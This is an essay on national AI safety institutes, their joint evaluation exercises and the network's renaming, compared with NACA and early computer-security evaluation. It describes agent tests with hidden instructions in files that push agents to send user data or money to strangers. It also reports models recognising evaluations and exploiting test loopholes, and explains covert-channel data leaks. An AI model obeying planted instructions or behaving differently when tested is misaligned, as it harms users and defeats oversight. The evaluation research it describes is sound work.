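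France has twice assigned AI evaluation to existing organizations. The first body was an AI Evaluation Center, which the Centre for Future Generations dates to July 2024. Inria, the national computer science institute, ran it with the national laboratory for metrology and testing. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA is a federation with no separate legal existence. It links those two organizations with the national cybersecurity agency and a government office of digital specialists, under the direction of the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. Because each member keeps its own staff, France avoids a contest for scarce experts, but the federation can move only as fast as its members agree to.

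India also announced its institute in January 2025, seven months after Mohanty and Bharadwaj examined whether the country needed one. The government adopted a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre under the national AI programme coordinates projects at universities and other research institutions. This design resembles CIFAR's half of the Canadian institute and suits a country with many engineering faculties but few people who have worked on frontier models.

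Australia waited the longest to set up an institute. Before it had one, it joined the international network of institutes and led one of the network's research tracks with Canada. The government announced an institute in November 2025, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Britain and the United States had by then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but Australia included it.

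### The European Union's AI Office

The European AI Office combines testing with enforcement, which none of these institutes does. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists one of the Office's units, A3, among the institutions that may play a similar role to the safety institutes. The European Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, so it too began without legislation. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted a few months later, gave the Office its duties.

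The difference is clearest in how each body gets access to a model. Singapore has Anthropic's promise of technical exchanges, and Canada has an agreement with Cohere. Under the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. From August 2026 the Act also lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can still dispute what the law requires, but they have to take part.

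This arrangement took a long time to build. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of large language models, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Singapore designated its institute much more quickly, but the EU's arrangement is harder to undo. A European commissioner who lost interest in AI safety could reorganize the Office and rename its units, but would need new legislation to remove its duties.

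### Did older hosts bring steadier names?

The table adds the British and American institutes for comparison.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Announced money | Who does the research | Name by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science ministry | None | £100 million (2023); a further £120 million (2026) | Own staff, contractors, grant holders | Changed once |
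| United States | November 2023 | NIST, an older standards agency | None | $10 million a year | Own staff, other agencies | Changed twice (June 2025 and 2026) |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Unclear | Agency staff | Unchanged |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | Designation by IMDA | S$50 million from 2022, for the whole centre | University researchers | Unchanged |
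| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government decision; funding agreement with CIFAR to March 2029 | C$50 million (2024); C$50 million (2026) | University and government researchers | Unchanged |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Article in the AI Basic Act, from 2026 | Unclear | Host's researchers | Unchanged |
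| France | January 2025 | Federation of existing bodies | Government decision | Unclear | Members' staff | No sign of a change |
| India | January 2025 | National AI programme | Government decision | Unclear | Universities and research institutions | No sign of a change |
| Australia | November 2025 | Industry department | Government decision | A$29.9 million | Own staff, partners | No sign of a change |
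| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; duties in the AI Act | Within the Commission's budget | Own staff, contractors | Unchanged |

An older host organization may help an institute keep its name, but does not guarantee it. The institutes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea were all placed in existing organizations, and all kept their names. The Singapore institute's account of its joint tests uses the network's new name but still calls the Japanese and Korean bodies AI Safety Institutes. The American institute was also placed in an older organization, NIST, which was more respected than most and had a long record of neutral measurement. A commerce secretary still renamed the institute and rewrote its tasks. Canada's institute has kept its name, though its central office is in a ministry, as Britain's is.

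There are too few cases to show much about whether the type of host affects renaming. Of the four institutes inside a single older agency or university, one changed its name, as did one of the three inside ministries. If Australia renamed its institute next year, institutes with older hosts would seem more likely to keep their names, but if Japan did, those in ministries would. The French, Indian and Australian bodies are also less than two years old, so they have had little time to change. The British institute was 15 months old when it dropped "safety" from its name, and the American one was 19 months old.

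Politics explains the pattern at least as well. Britain's renaming and the first American one each followed a change of governing party. The second American one, in 2026, reflected President Trump's preferred word for AI. The same party has governed Singapore since independence, and the Liberals stayed in office when Canada changed prime minister in March 2025. South Korea's institute, however, kept its name after an opposition candidate won the presidency in June 2025, following the previous president's removal. An established host may have helped, but so may the AI Basic Act, which parliament had passed before the election. One case is not enough to separate these two possible causes.

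The smaller institutes may also have kept their names partly because fewer powerful people cared what they were called. Most of the leading Western AI companies are American, and much of Google DeepMind is in Britain. Ministers are more likely to take an interest in an institute that can embarrass such companies or delay their products than in a centre that checks how well models handle Farsi or Tamil.

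An institute's mandate can change while its name stays the same. In 2024 Canada and Britain called their agreement a partnership on the "Science of AI Safety". The 2026 version is a partnership on "AI security", and sensitive reports are to pass through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Canada's prime minister had signed a call for control of frontier AI models three weeks earlier, although the CIFAR programme had begun with more familiar risks. The Canadian institute's name is an even weaker guide to its mandate because its French title has always included *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. At the launch, the English version of the innovation minister's statement called it the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security".

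If hosting does protect an institute, the most likely reason is the contracts and people involved. The Canadian government has promised CIFAR money until March 2029, and professors in several provinces have relied on that promise to build projects and hire postdoctoral researchers. A minister could rename the office in Ottawa in a day. Redirecting the research, which no Canadian government has yet tried, would be harder because it would mean ending or renegotiating an agreement with a charity, and universities would probably complain loudly.

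## The international network of institutes and its change of name

The institutes also belong to a network, in which nine countries and the European Union compare how they test AI models. It began at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government announced that the network would bring together publicly backed bodies similar to its own institute, which would align their research, standards and testing.

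The network's members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces these differences to a September 2024 announcement by Gina Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

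The network's members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. Some had little to contribute yet, since Canada's institute was only days old and Australia had none.

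### Three teams and one model

American, British and Singaporean teams finished the first joint test in time for that meeting. During October and November, they ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them because the purpose was to try out the procedure.

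One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans even used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, mostly because of the institutes' own software. After exchanging code and logs, the teams found that their programs extracted the answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

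The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions and scored 73.3 and 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time improving its prompt and scored 82.7. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, though their margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The margins evidently did not account for the choice of prompt, so anyone who saw only one team's result would have thought it far more certain than it was.

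Both prompts were valid. A basic prompt shows roughly what a casual user would get, while a carefully tuned one comes closer to showing the most the model can do, which matters more if the concern is a determined attacker. An established field would normally have a convention for which result to report.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The members presented their second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led its main part, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring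 its safeguards). Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language did the same.

Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English. But the human and automated graders disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in four other languages. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the 11.4-point gap between the models' average scores. Most often, the graders disagreed about answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the automated grader accepted because of the warning. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this answer,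 but the human grader did not.

The human graders weren't fully reliable either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. Translation also caused problems. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested misuse, because Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The correct verdict depended on which country's law the grader applied.

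Britain led a smaller part on cybersecurity, with tests in English, Japanese and Korean. The members had learned from the pilot, and this time they agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British institute's software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these changes with speeding up the review. The members still had no standard rubric for grading answers.

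### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest so far. Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used the American center's version of one benchmark. According to the Australian Government, the United States did attend the network's meeting in July 2025.

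Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, which the report does not name, each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. A third group was vague enough that a careless agent might leak sensitive information. The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

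These figures reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for the second reason. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team concluded that both agents seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English only because they were worse at carrying them out. It expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

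The samples were small as well. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 8 percentage points, not counting errors in translation or grading. Many of the differences between languages could therefore be due to chance. Grading was also harder than for conversations. Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The automated judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human graders disagreed among themselves about subtler cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

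In the cybersecurity tests, which Britain led, the members deliberately varied the settings. They gave two openly released models, E and F, hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Several of the changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes, and agents that lost a tool usually found a workaround. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly changed Model F's. (The report's closing recommendations contradict this analysis by swapping the two models.) The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about two-thirds of Intercode and a tenth of Cybench.

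Some of the failures had little to do with the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults are a particular problem in a test for dangerous abilities because they make a model look less capable than it is.

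Repeated attempts also raised the question of what to count. For 57% of the Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An evaluator could honestly report either number, but an attacker who can keep trying would care about the 65%. The fraud and leakage tests relied on only a single run.

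Laboratories can disagree even in a mature field. Chemists also send the same sample to several laboratories to see whether their results match. But they usually begin with a written procedure and a reference material of known composition, whereas the network's members were still finding out which choices a procedure would have to specify.

### Problems that better procedure will not solve

Even a perfectly repeatable test may be a poor guide to what a model does after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also found that such testing had become harder over the previous year because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them, so dangerous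 abilities could go unnoticed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Apollo Research's tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo concluded that the tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. The network had seen a mild form of this in its third exercise, where agents working in English seemed to realise at least seven times that their surroundings were simulated.

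By 2026 there was plenty of advice on the more ordinary problems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and extracted 730 items from them. The studies largely agreed that reporting was weak. The review also warned that a better metric or statistical method may not help if the evaluator has defined the question badly or misreads the result. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) described evaluation methods as "still maturing".

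### The new name

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects the group's changing priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. It also stresses that public trust would help countries adopt AI and create jobs.

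In February 2026 UK AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points on which members agreed in San Diego, including that evaluations need a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat them and that reports should give estimates of uncertainty. Most of these points are taught to first-year students in older laboratory sciences. Members and companies had not settled more fundamental questions, such as how to test a whole AI system as opposed to a model, how much evaluators should disclose, and whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

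The network met again in Seoul in July, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed its first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had also written papers on some of the open questions. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first work out which results would change a decision, and to start with cheap tests.

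The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), draws on the same kinds of difficulty the joint tests ran into. It tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample and to record every change to a prompt. But it covers only existing, automatically graded tests, and it doesn't explain how to interpret their results. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something harmful or otherwise difficult. Much of the British institute's work falls into these categories.

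### A retreat or a better description?

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the missing word, and the change can be seen as a retreat. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. NIST, whose center hosted the San Diego meeting, described the network alongside aims such as promoting innovation and reflecting American values. The network's new guide is for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments adopt AI, and one of its examples concerns hiring software. The members also could not agree that an evaluation needs a risk model, and an evaluation without one may have little to do with safety.

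The other reading is that the new name describes what the network had been doing all along. Under its old name, it began by testing a model on school mathematics, and it repeatedly stated that its joint tests were about methods, not whether a model was safe. The Australian Government's page on the third exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), now credits that work to the network under its new name. Governments can also work together on measurement while they disagree about regulation. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* finds growing agreement across jurisdictions that evaluations need to improve, even though the EU, China and the United States govern AI differently.

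The second reading explains why the members added the new words better than it explains why they removed "safety". Their results show that they first needed a science of measurement, but they could have called it a science of safety measurement. They probably dropped the word for political reasons, since the American center could more easily accept a name without it, and the network would have lost a great deal if the Americans had left. The work itself has not clearly moved away from safety. The guide gives the risk of cyber misuse as one reason to run an evaluation, and the members plan to pay particular attention to agents next. They have not committed to uplift studies or tests of how models tend to behave, which the guide mentions only as possible future work.

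## Aeronautics, where a government body came when few universities taught the subject

Aeronautics, like AI safety, was a young subject that universities had barely begun to teach when a government set up a laboratory for it. When the US Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915, American universities had been offering courses on flight for about a year. Roland (1985), in *Model Research*, a history written for NASA, judges that the NACA was arguably the world's leading centre of aeronautical research for most of its 43 years. University departments developed alongside it, mostly ten years or more after its founding. Its history is therefore a fair test of whether it is unusual, or harmful, for a government to act before universities do.

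### A rider and $5,000 a year

Universities began teaching aeronautics slightly before the government body was created. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Michigan both started courses in 1914 (Eberhardt and Komerath, *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics*, 2009). Jerome Hunsaker, the naval officer who taught at MIT, had toured Europe's laboratories the year before to prepare. But American universities did almost no research on the subject. The order was different in Germany, where the University of Göttingen had had an aerodynamics laboratory under Ludwig Prandtl since 1908.

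American enthusiasts took their model from Britain. In 1909 the British government had appointed an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a group of scientists and engineers who supervised research at the National Physical Laboratory and advised the army and navy. Several attempts to copy it in Washington failed between 1911 and 1914, partly because people disagreed about what kind of subject aeronautics was. Supporters of the Smithsonian Institution saw it as a science and wanted the proposed laboratory there. David Taylor, who ran the navy's model basin, insisted that it was engineering. MIT's president agreed with Taylor but thought the laboratory belonged near a university. More than a century later, members of Congress complained to NIST that the scope of AI safety was also disputed.

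Charles Walcott, the Smithsonian's secretary, finally succeeded by asking for very little. He proposed a committee to "supervise and direct the scientific study of the problems of flight", and mentioned a laboratory only in case someone later put one under the committee's direction. Friendly members of Congress attached the proposal to a naval appropriations bill, which was sure to pass because of the war in Europe. President Woodrow Wilson signed it on 3 March 1915 and, according to NASA, appointed the first twelve members a month later. The committee had $5,000 a year for five years. Four of the twelve members were university professors, and the rest were government officials or military officers.

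The new committee wrote to 112 universities, among others, and found very little going on in aeronautics. It spent most of its first year's budget on research at outside institutions. The largest early contract, for $4,000, went to William Durand of Stanford, who studied propellers. Durand was a member of the committee and took part in the decision. Roland says this would now count as a clear conflict of interest, but thinks Durand was probably the best person for the job. The committee also had to settle the subject's vocabulary, and took 17 years and six technical reports to define a "right-hand engine".

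### What the Langley laboratory supplied

In August 1916 Congress gave the NACA $85,000, more than half of it for a laboratory. Langley, near Hampton in Virginia, opened in June 1920 with three modest buildings, one of which held a wind tunnel. A wind tunnel blows air past a model of an aircraft or wing so that researchers can measure the forces on it. MIT and Stanford already had small ones, but results from a small model do not automatically apply to a full-sized aircraft. Whether they do depends mainly on the Reynolds number:

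Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the object and μ the air's viscosity. If the model and the aircraft have the same Reynolds number, air flows around them in a similar way, at least well below the speed of sound. A one-tenth-scale model has only one-tenth of the aircraft's length, so researchers testing a 100-mile-an-hour aircraft would need a 1,000-mile-an-hour wind to compensate. That wind would be supersonic, which distorts the results in other ways.

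Max Munk, a student of Prandtl's who joined the NACA in 1921, raised the density instead. Air at ten atmospheres is about ten times as dense as ordinary air and hardly more viscous, so it gives a one-tenth-scale model the right Reynolds number. Munk enclosed a wind tunnel in a steel tank that could withstand 21 atmospheres. Others had understood the theory, but nobody had built such a tunnel. The staff went on to test families of wing shapes, varying the curvature and thickness a little each time, and published the measurements. Designers could then choose a wing section from the NACA's reports.

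Langley's best-known result was a cowling, or engine cover, developed using a larger tunnel that was finished in 1927 and could hold a full-sized engine and fuselage. Many aircraft of the time had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out like spokes into the airstream, which cools them but also slows the aircraft. At a conference at Langley in 1927, manufacturers asked for research on covering these engines. Within about a year, the staff had designed a cowling that enclosed almost the whole engine and guided cooling air over the cylinders. The NACA predicted that it would cut drag by 60% and increase speed by 14%. In February 1929, a Lockheed aircraft with the new cowling crossed the United States in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes.

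The 60% reduction in drag presumably describes the engine and the parts around it. It cannot refer to the whole aircraft, because the power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so a 14% gain in speed from the same engine implies that total drag at a given speed fell by about a third (1 − 1/1.14³ ≈ 0.33). The NACA's claim to originality was also open to dispute, because a researcher at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had already published a simpler, ring-shaped cowling. But the NACA had tested its design at full size and released the details without patenting them, and manufacturers around the world adopted it.

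By 1958 the NACA had published more than 16,000 reports. Outsiders could use its data and check it for mistakes, which they could rarely do with the AI institutes' early evaluations.

### How the universities caught up

In the early 1920s only five American universities offered courses in aeronautics, and only MIT and Michigan had degree programmes. This left the aircraft industry without a pool of trained engineers, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes. Daniel Guggenheim, who had made a fortune in mining and smelting, set out to create one with his son Harry, a former navy flyer. In June 1925 Daniel gave $500,000 to New York University. The following January he announced a larger scheme, the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, in a letter to the commerce secretary, according to HistoryNet. The table, drawn from Eberhardt and Komerath, lists the main university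 grants.

| University | Grant | Main use | Teaching before the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | $500,000 (1925, before the Fund) | Laboratories, a wind tunnel and assistants | Elementary class from 1923 |
| California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | $305,000 | Graduate school and 10-foot wind tunnel | Special courses |
| Stanford | $195,000 | Laboratory and two professors | Special courses |
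| Michigan | $78,000 | Wind tunnel and a chair | Degree programme |
| MIT | $230,000 | Classrooms and offices | Degree programme |
| Washington | $290,000 | Building, which the state equipped | Occasional courses |
| Georgia School of Technology | $300,000 (1930) | Building, 9-foot wind tunnel and an endowment | None |

These grants come to just under $1.9 million. Including research centres at four other universities, the family gave more than $2.6 million to higher education. The Fund also supported work outside universities, such as research on flying in fog. JTA's *Guggenheim Aviation Fund Ends Work* put its total spending at nearly $5 million. According to JTA's *$140,000 Guggenheim Fund to Congress Library* (1929), the Fund's closing grants included money for a collection of aeronautical books at the Library of Congress. Georgia received the last of the university money. Time reported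 that the trustees liked its location and high engineering requirements. Its record of training army engineers and airmen probably helped too.

The Fund paid for chairs, degrees and laboratories within about five years. It could do so quickly because it mostly chose universities where someone already taught the subject. Philanthropists have also paid for much of AI safety, but more often through fellowships and non-profits than through university departments.

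People moved between the government laboratory and the universities. Edward Warner left MIT to become Langley's chief physicist in 1919, returned to MIT to teach, and joined the NACA's governing committee in 1929. Stanford used some of its Guggenheim money to hire Elliott Reid, an aerodynamicist from Langley. Hunsaker later headed MIT's aeronautics department while chairing the NACA. Durand was a Stanford professor, a member of the NACA and a trustee of the Fund, which made him unusually well placed to help when Stanford applied for a grant.

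### Did the head start do harm?

The NACA gave universities little help in building up the subject after its first few years, though it did not stop them. In 1935 it decided to ask for $25,000 for university research, nearly as much as it had spent on this in the previous twenty years. Around that time Alexander Klemin, who ran New York University's Guggenheim school, argued that research should be spread among independent minds. Joseph Ames, the NACA's chairman and a physicist from Johns Hopkins University, wrote beside Klemin's argument that this would "undo good".

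A sharper conflict began in the late 1930s, when Caltech asked the government to pay for a new wind tunnel to serve aircraft firms in southern California. The NACA saw a rival. It obtained a second laboratory of its own in California, mainly to be near the industry but also, on Roland's account, to prevent Caltech from dominating research on the west coast. Caltech did not get its federal tunnel at that point. (The new laboratory was close to Stanford, whose aeronautics department later recruited from it.)

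Langley's equipment also influenced what its staff studied. They had the best wind tunnels in the world and concentrated on aerodynamics, giving less attention to engines, structures and helicopters. The NACA failed to foresee jet propulsion, which did lasting damage to its reputation. A stronger academic field might have corrected this, since the military and industry depended on the NACA and had reasons not to criticize it in public. But universities could miss the same opportunity. Charles Taylor, an MIT professor, had wanted Guggenheim money for research on gas turbines, the basis of the jet engine, but MIT asked for a building instead.

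Roland admits he was more alert to the NACA's failings than to its virtues, and he does not think the evidence settles how much the committee contributed to American aviation. Still, the record gives little reason to think Congress should have waited. The universities of 1915 could not have paid for Langley's tunnels. Even Guggenheim's largest gift was smaller than the $525,000 Congress provided in the 1930 budget just to begin a tunnel big enough for a full-size aircraft. The harm came later, when an established laboratory protected its territory from universities that could by then do more.

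### How far aeronautics resembles AI safety

Unlike the British and American AI institutes, the NACA was established by statute, so no cabinet member could abolish it by announcement. Even so, President Herbert Hoover supported people who wanted to abolish or transfer it in the early 1930s, and Congress gave it no construction money directly from 1931 until 1937. In 1937 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, recommended abolishing it. The Senate then cut $100,000 from its budget, but a congressman from Virginia, Langley's home state, got the money restored. The statute gave the NACA's supporters time to defend it, but they had to do so repeatedly.

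Two groups of firms held the main aircraft patents, but this did not give them the kind of control over the NACA's subject that a few companies have over frontier models. In December 1916 one group demanded a 5% royalty on every aircraft sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each manufacturer, and production was close to a standstill when the United States was about to enter the First World War. The NACA helped negotiate an agreement under which the firms shared their patents. It had considerable leverage, because Congress had authorized $1 million to buy or condemn the patents. The patents were public documents and did not prevent the NACA from testing a wing in a wind tunnel, whereas the AI institutes cannot study a closed model in this way unless its owner gives them access.

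Companies also had more reason to cooperate with the NACA, which mainly helped them build better aircraft and did not decide whether an aircraft was safe to sell. The AI institutes may also help companies find faults, but an unfavourable result can embarrass a developer or delay a product. In this respect, the NACA's work was closer to the "innovation" in the American center's later names than to the "safety" in its first name.

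The largest difference between aeronautics and AI evaluation is in the testing. Aeronautical researchers could rely on established physics and use the Reynolds number to judge when a result from a scale model would carry over to a real aircraft, though in 1920 they could still only guess at the corrections for scale. AI evaluators have no comparable law that connects an AI model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour after release. Some AI models also appear to recognize tests and behave differently in them, a problem that researchers testing wings in wind tunnels did not have.

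American aeronautics could also draw on a more developed academic field abroad. Munk brought Prandtl's methods to Langley, and Theodore von Kármán, another of Prandtl's students, came from Aachen to lead Caltech's laboratory. When the AI institutes opened, no other country had an established discipline of AI safety to recruit from.

### From NACA to NASA

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the Eisenhower administration soon decided to build a civilian space agency around the NACA. John Victory, the NACA's first employee, thought a new name might be enough. In February 1958 he told a former member not to be surprised if someone in Congress proposed a "National Advisory Committee for Astronautics". But the law Eisenhower signed that July also replaced the governing committee with a single administrator, an arrangement budget officials had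 wanted for years, and gave the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) responsibility for a civilian space programme.

The NACA closed on 30 September 1958. NASA took over its facilities, employees and annual budget, and continued its aeronautical research. Hugh Dryden, the NACA's director, became deputy administrator. He had seemed the obvious choice to lead the new agency, but he had dismissed as a stunt a plan to send a man briefly into space, and members of Congress wanted more enthusiasm. The way of working changed more than the staff did. The NACA had done most of its research in its own laboratories, but NASA was soon spending up to 90% of its budget on outside contracts.

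Six of the seven Guggenheim university schools also lasted, with aeronautics programmes still active in 2009. The exception was New York University, which had received the largest grant. It closed its programme in 1973, when administrators doubted that engineering had much of a future there.

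## Computer security, where government evaluation came before an academic field

The Computer Security Center is a closer precedent for the AI institutes than the NACA, which tested aircraft mainly to help manufacturers improve them. The US Defense Department set up the center in January 1981 to test commercial software and publish grades for it. The center was part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Few universities taught computer security at the time, and the center had to grade products while researchers were still working out what a secure computer was.

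### Two military reports

The problem began with time-sharing, which in the 1960s let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The universities that developed it had to stop one person's program from overwriting another's, but worried much less about users reading each other's files. In their history of the subject, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recall that people still logged in to Edinburgh University's system with four-letter passwords in the late 1980s. The armed forces had to worry about users reading each other's files because they wanted to keep secret and unclassified files on the same expensive machine.

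In 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its findings appeared in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The report concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not if some users were outsiders. The task force wanted a "technical agent" to certify systems, and suggested the NSA as a candidate. It thought the need was immediate but warned that such a body would be hard to create quickly because certification was "a new technical area", much the same difficulty that British ministers faced in 2023.

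The Pentagon kept the Defense Science Board report classified until 1975. When RAND reissued it in 1979, Ware noted that civilian agencies and industry had generally not had access to it. The report therefore can't have contributed much at first to teaching or research outside defence.

Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a recent doctorate from MIT, thought the Ware report listed problems and offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second study, which Anderson (1972) summarized in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson added that a failed attack would not show that a system was secure, since the attackers might have lacked skill. Tests of AI models have the same limitation when evaluators look for a dangerous ability and don't find it.

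Anderson's panel proposed to design security in from the start. A small piece of software, the security kernel, would check every request for data. It had to resist tampering and be simple enough for people to analyse completely. The Air Force also paid for a mathematical definition of security, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. In simplified form, it has two rules:

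- a program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file);
- a program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file).

Here L is the level of clearance or secrecy, from unclassified to top secret. The first rule is the ordinary one for paper documents. The second guards against a program that secretly copies top-secret data into an unclassified file while doing its normal job.

Programs could still get around both rules. Suppose a top-secret program repeatedly opens and closes a shared unclassified file. Other programs cannot write to the file while it is open, so a cooperating program can keep trying to write to it and read each success or failure as a one or a zero. Designers could not remove all of these "covert channels" without slowing the machine for everyone. The center later advised that channels slower than one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. At that speed, a program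 could leak up to 86,400 bits a day, or nearly 11,000 characters of text.

### A fight over where to put the center

The Air Force suddenly stopped funding this work in 1976. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the NSA, revived it with a different plan. He wanted companies to build security into their ordinary products and a government agency to evaluate them. The NSA was the obvious choice, but it was used to giving cleared contractors detailed secret instructions, so in early 1980 Walker proposed a center at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

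That August Walker explained the idea to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president. Inman then offered to support a center inside the NSA but separate from its communications security staff, a compromise he had already worked out with Walker's superior.

In 1985 the center became the National Computer Security Center, partly because officials hoped to serve civilian agencies and businesses too. That year the NSA also merged its computer and communications security work. In 1990 it absorbed the center's research and evaluation, so the center lost much of its independence soon after it was renamed.

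### From class D to class A1

The center graded products against the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book and first issued in August 1983. Each class kept the requirements of the class below it and added more. The table combines the Orange Book's rules with MacKenzie and Pottinger's account of the top three classes.

| Class | What the vendor had to show | Evaluators' own attacks |
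|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product had failed to reach a higher class | None specified |
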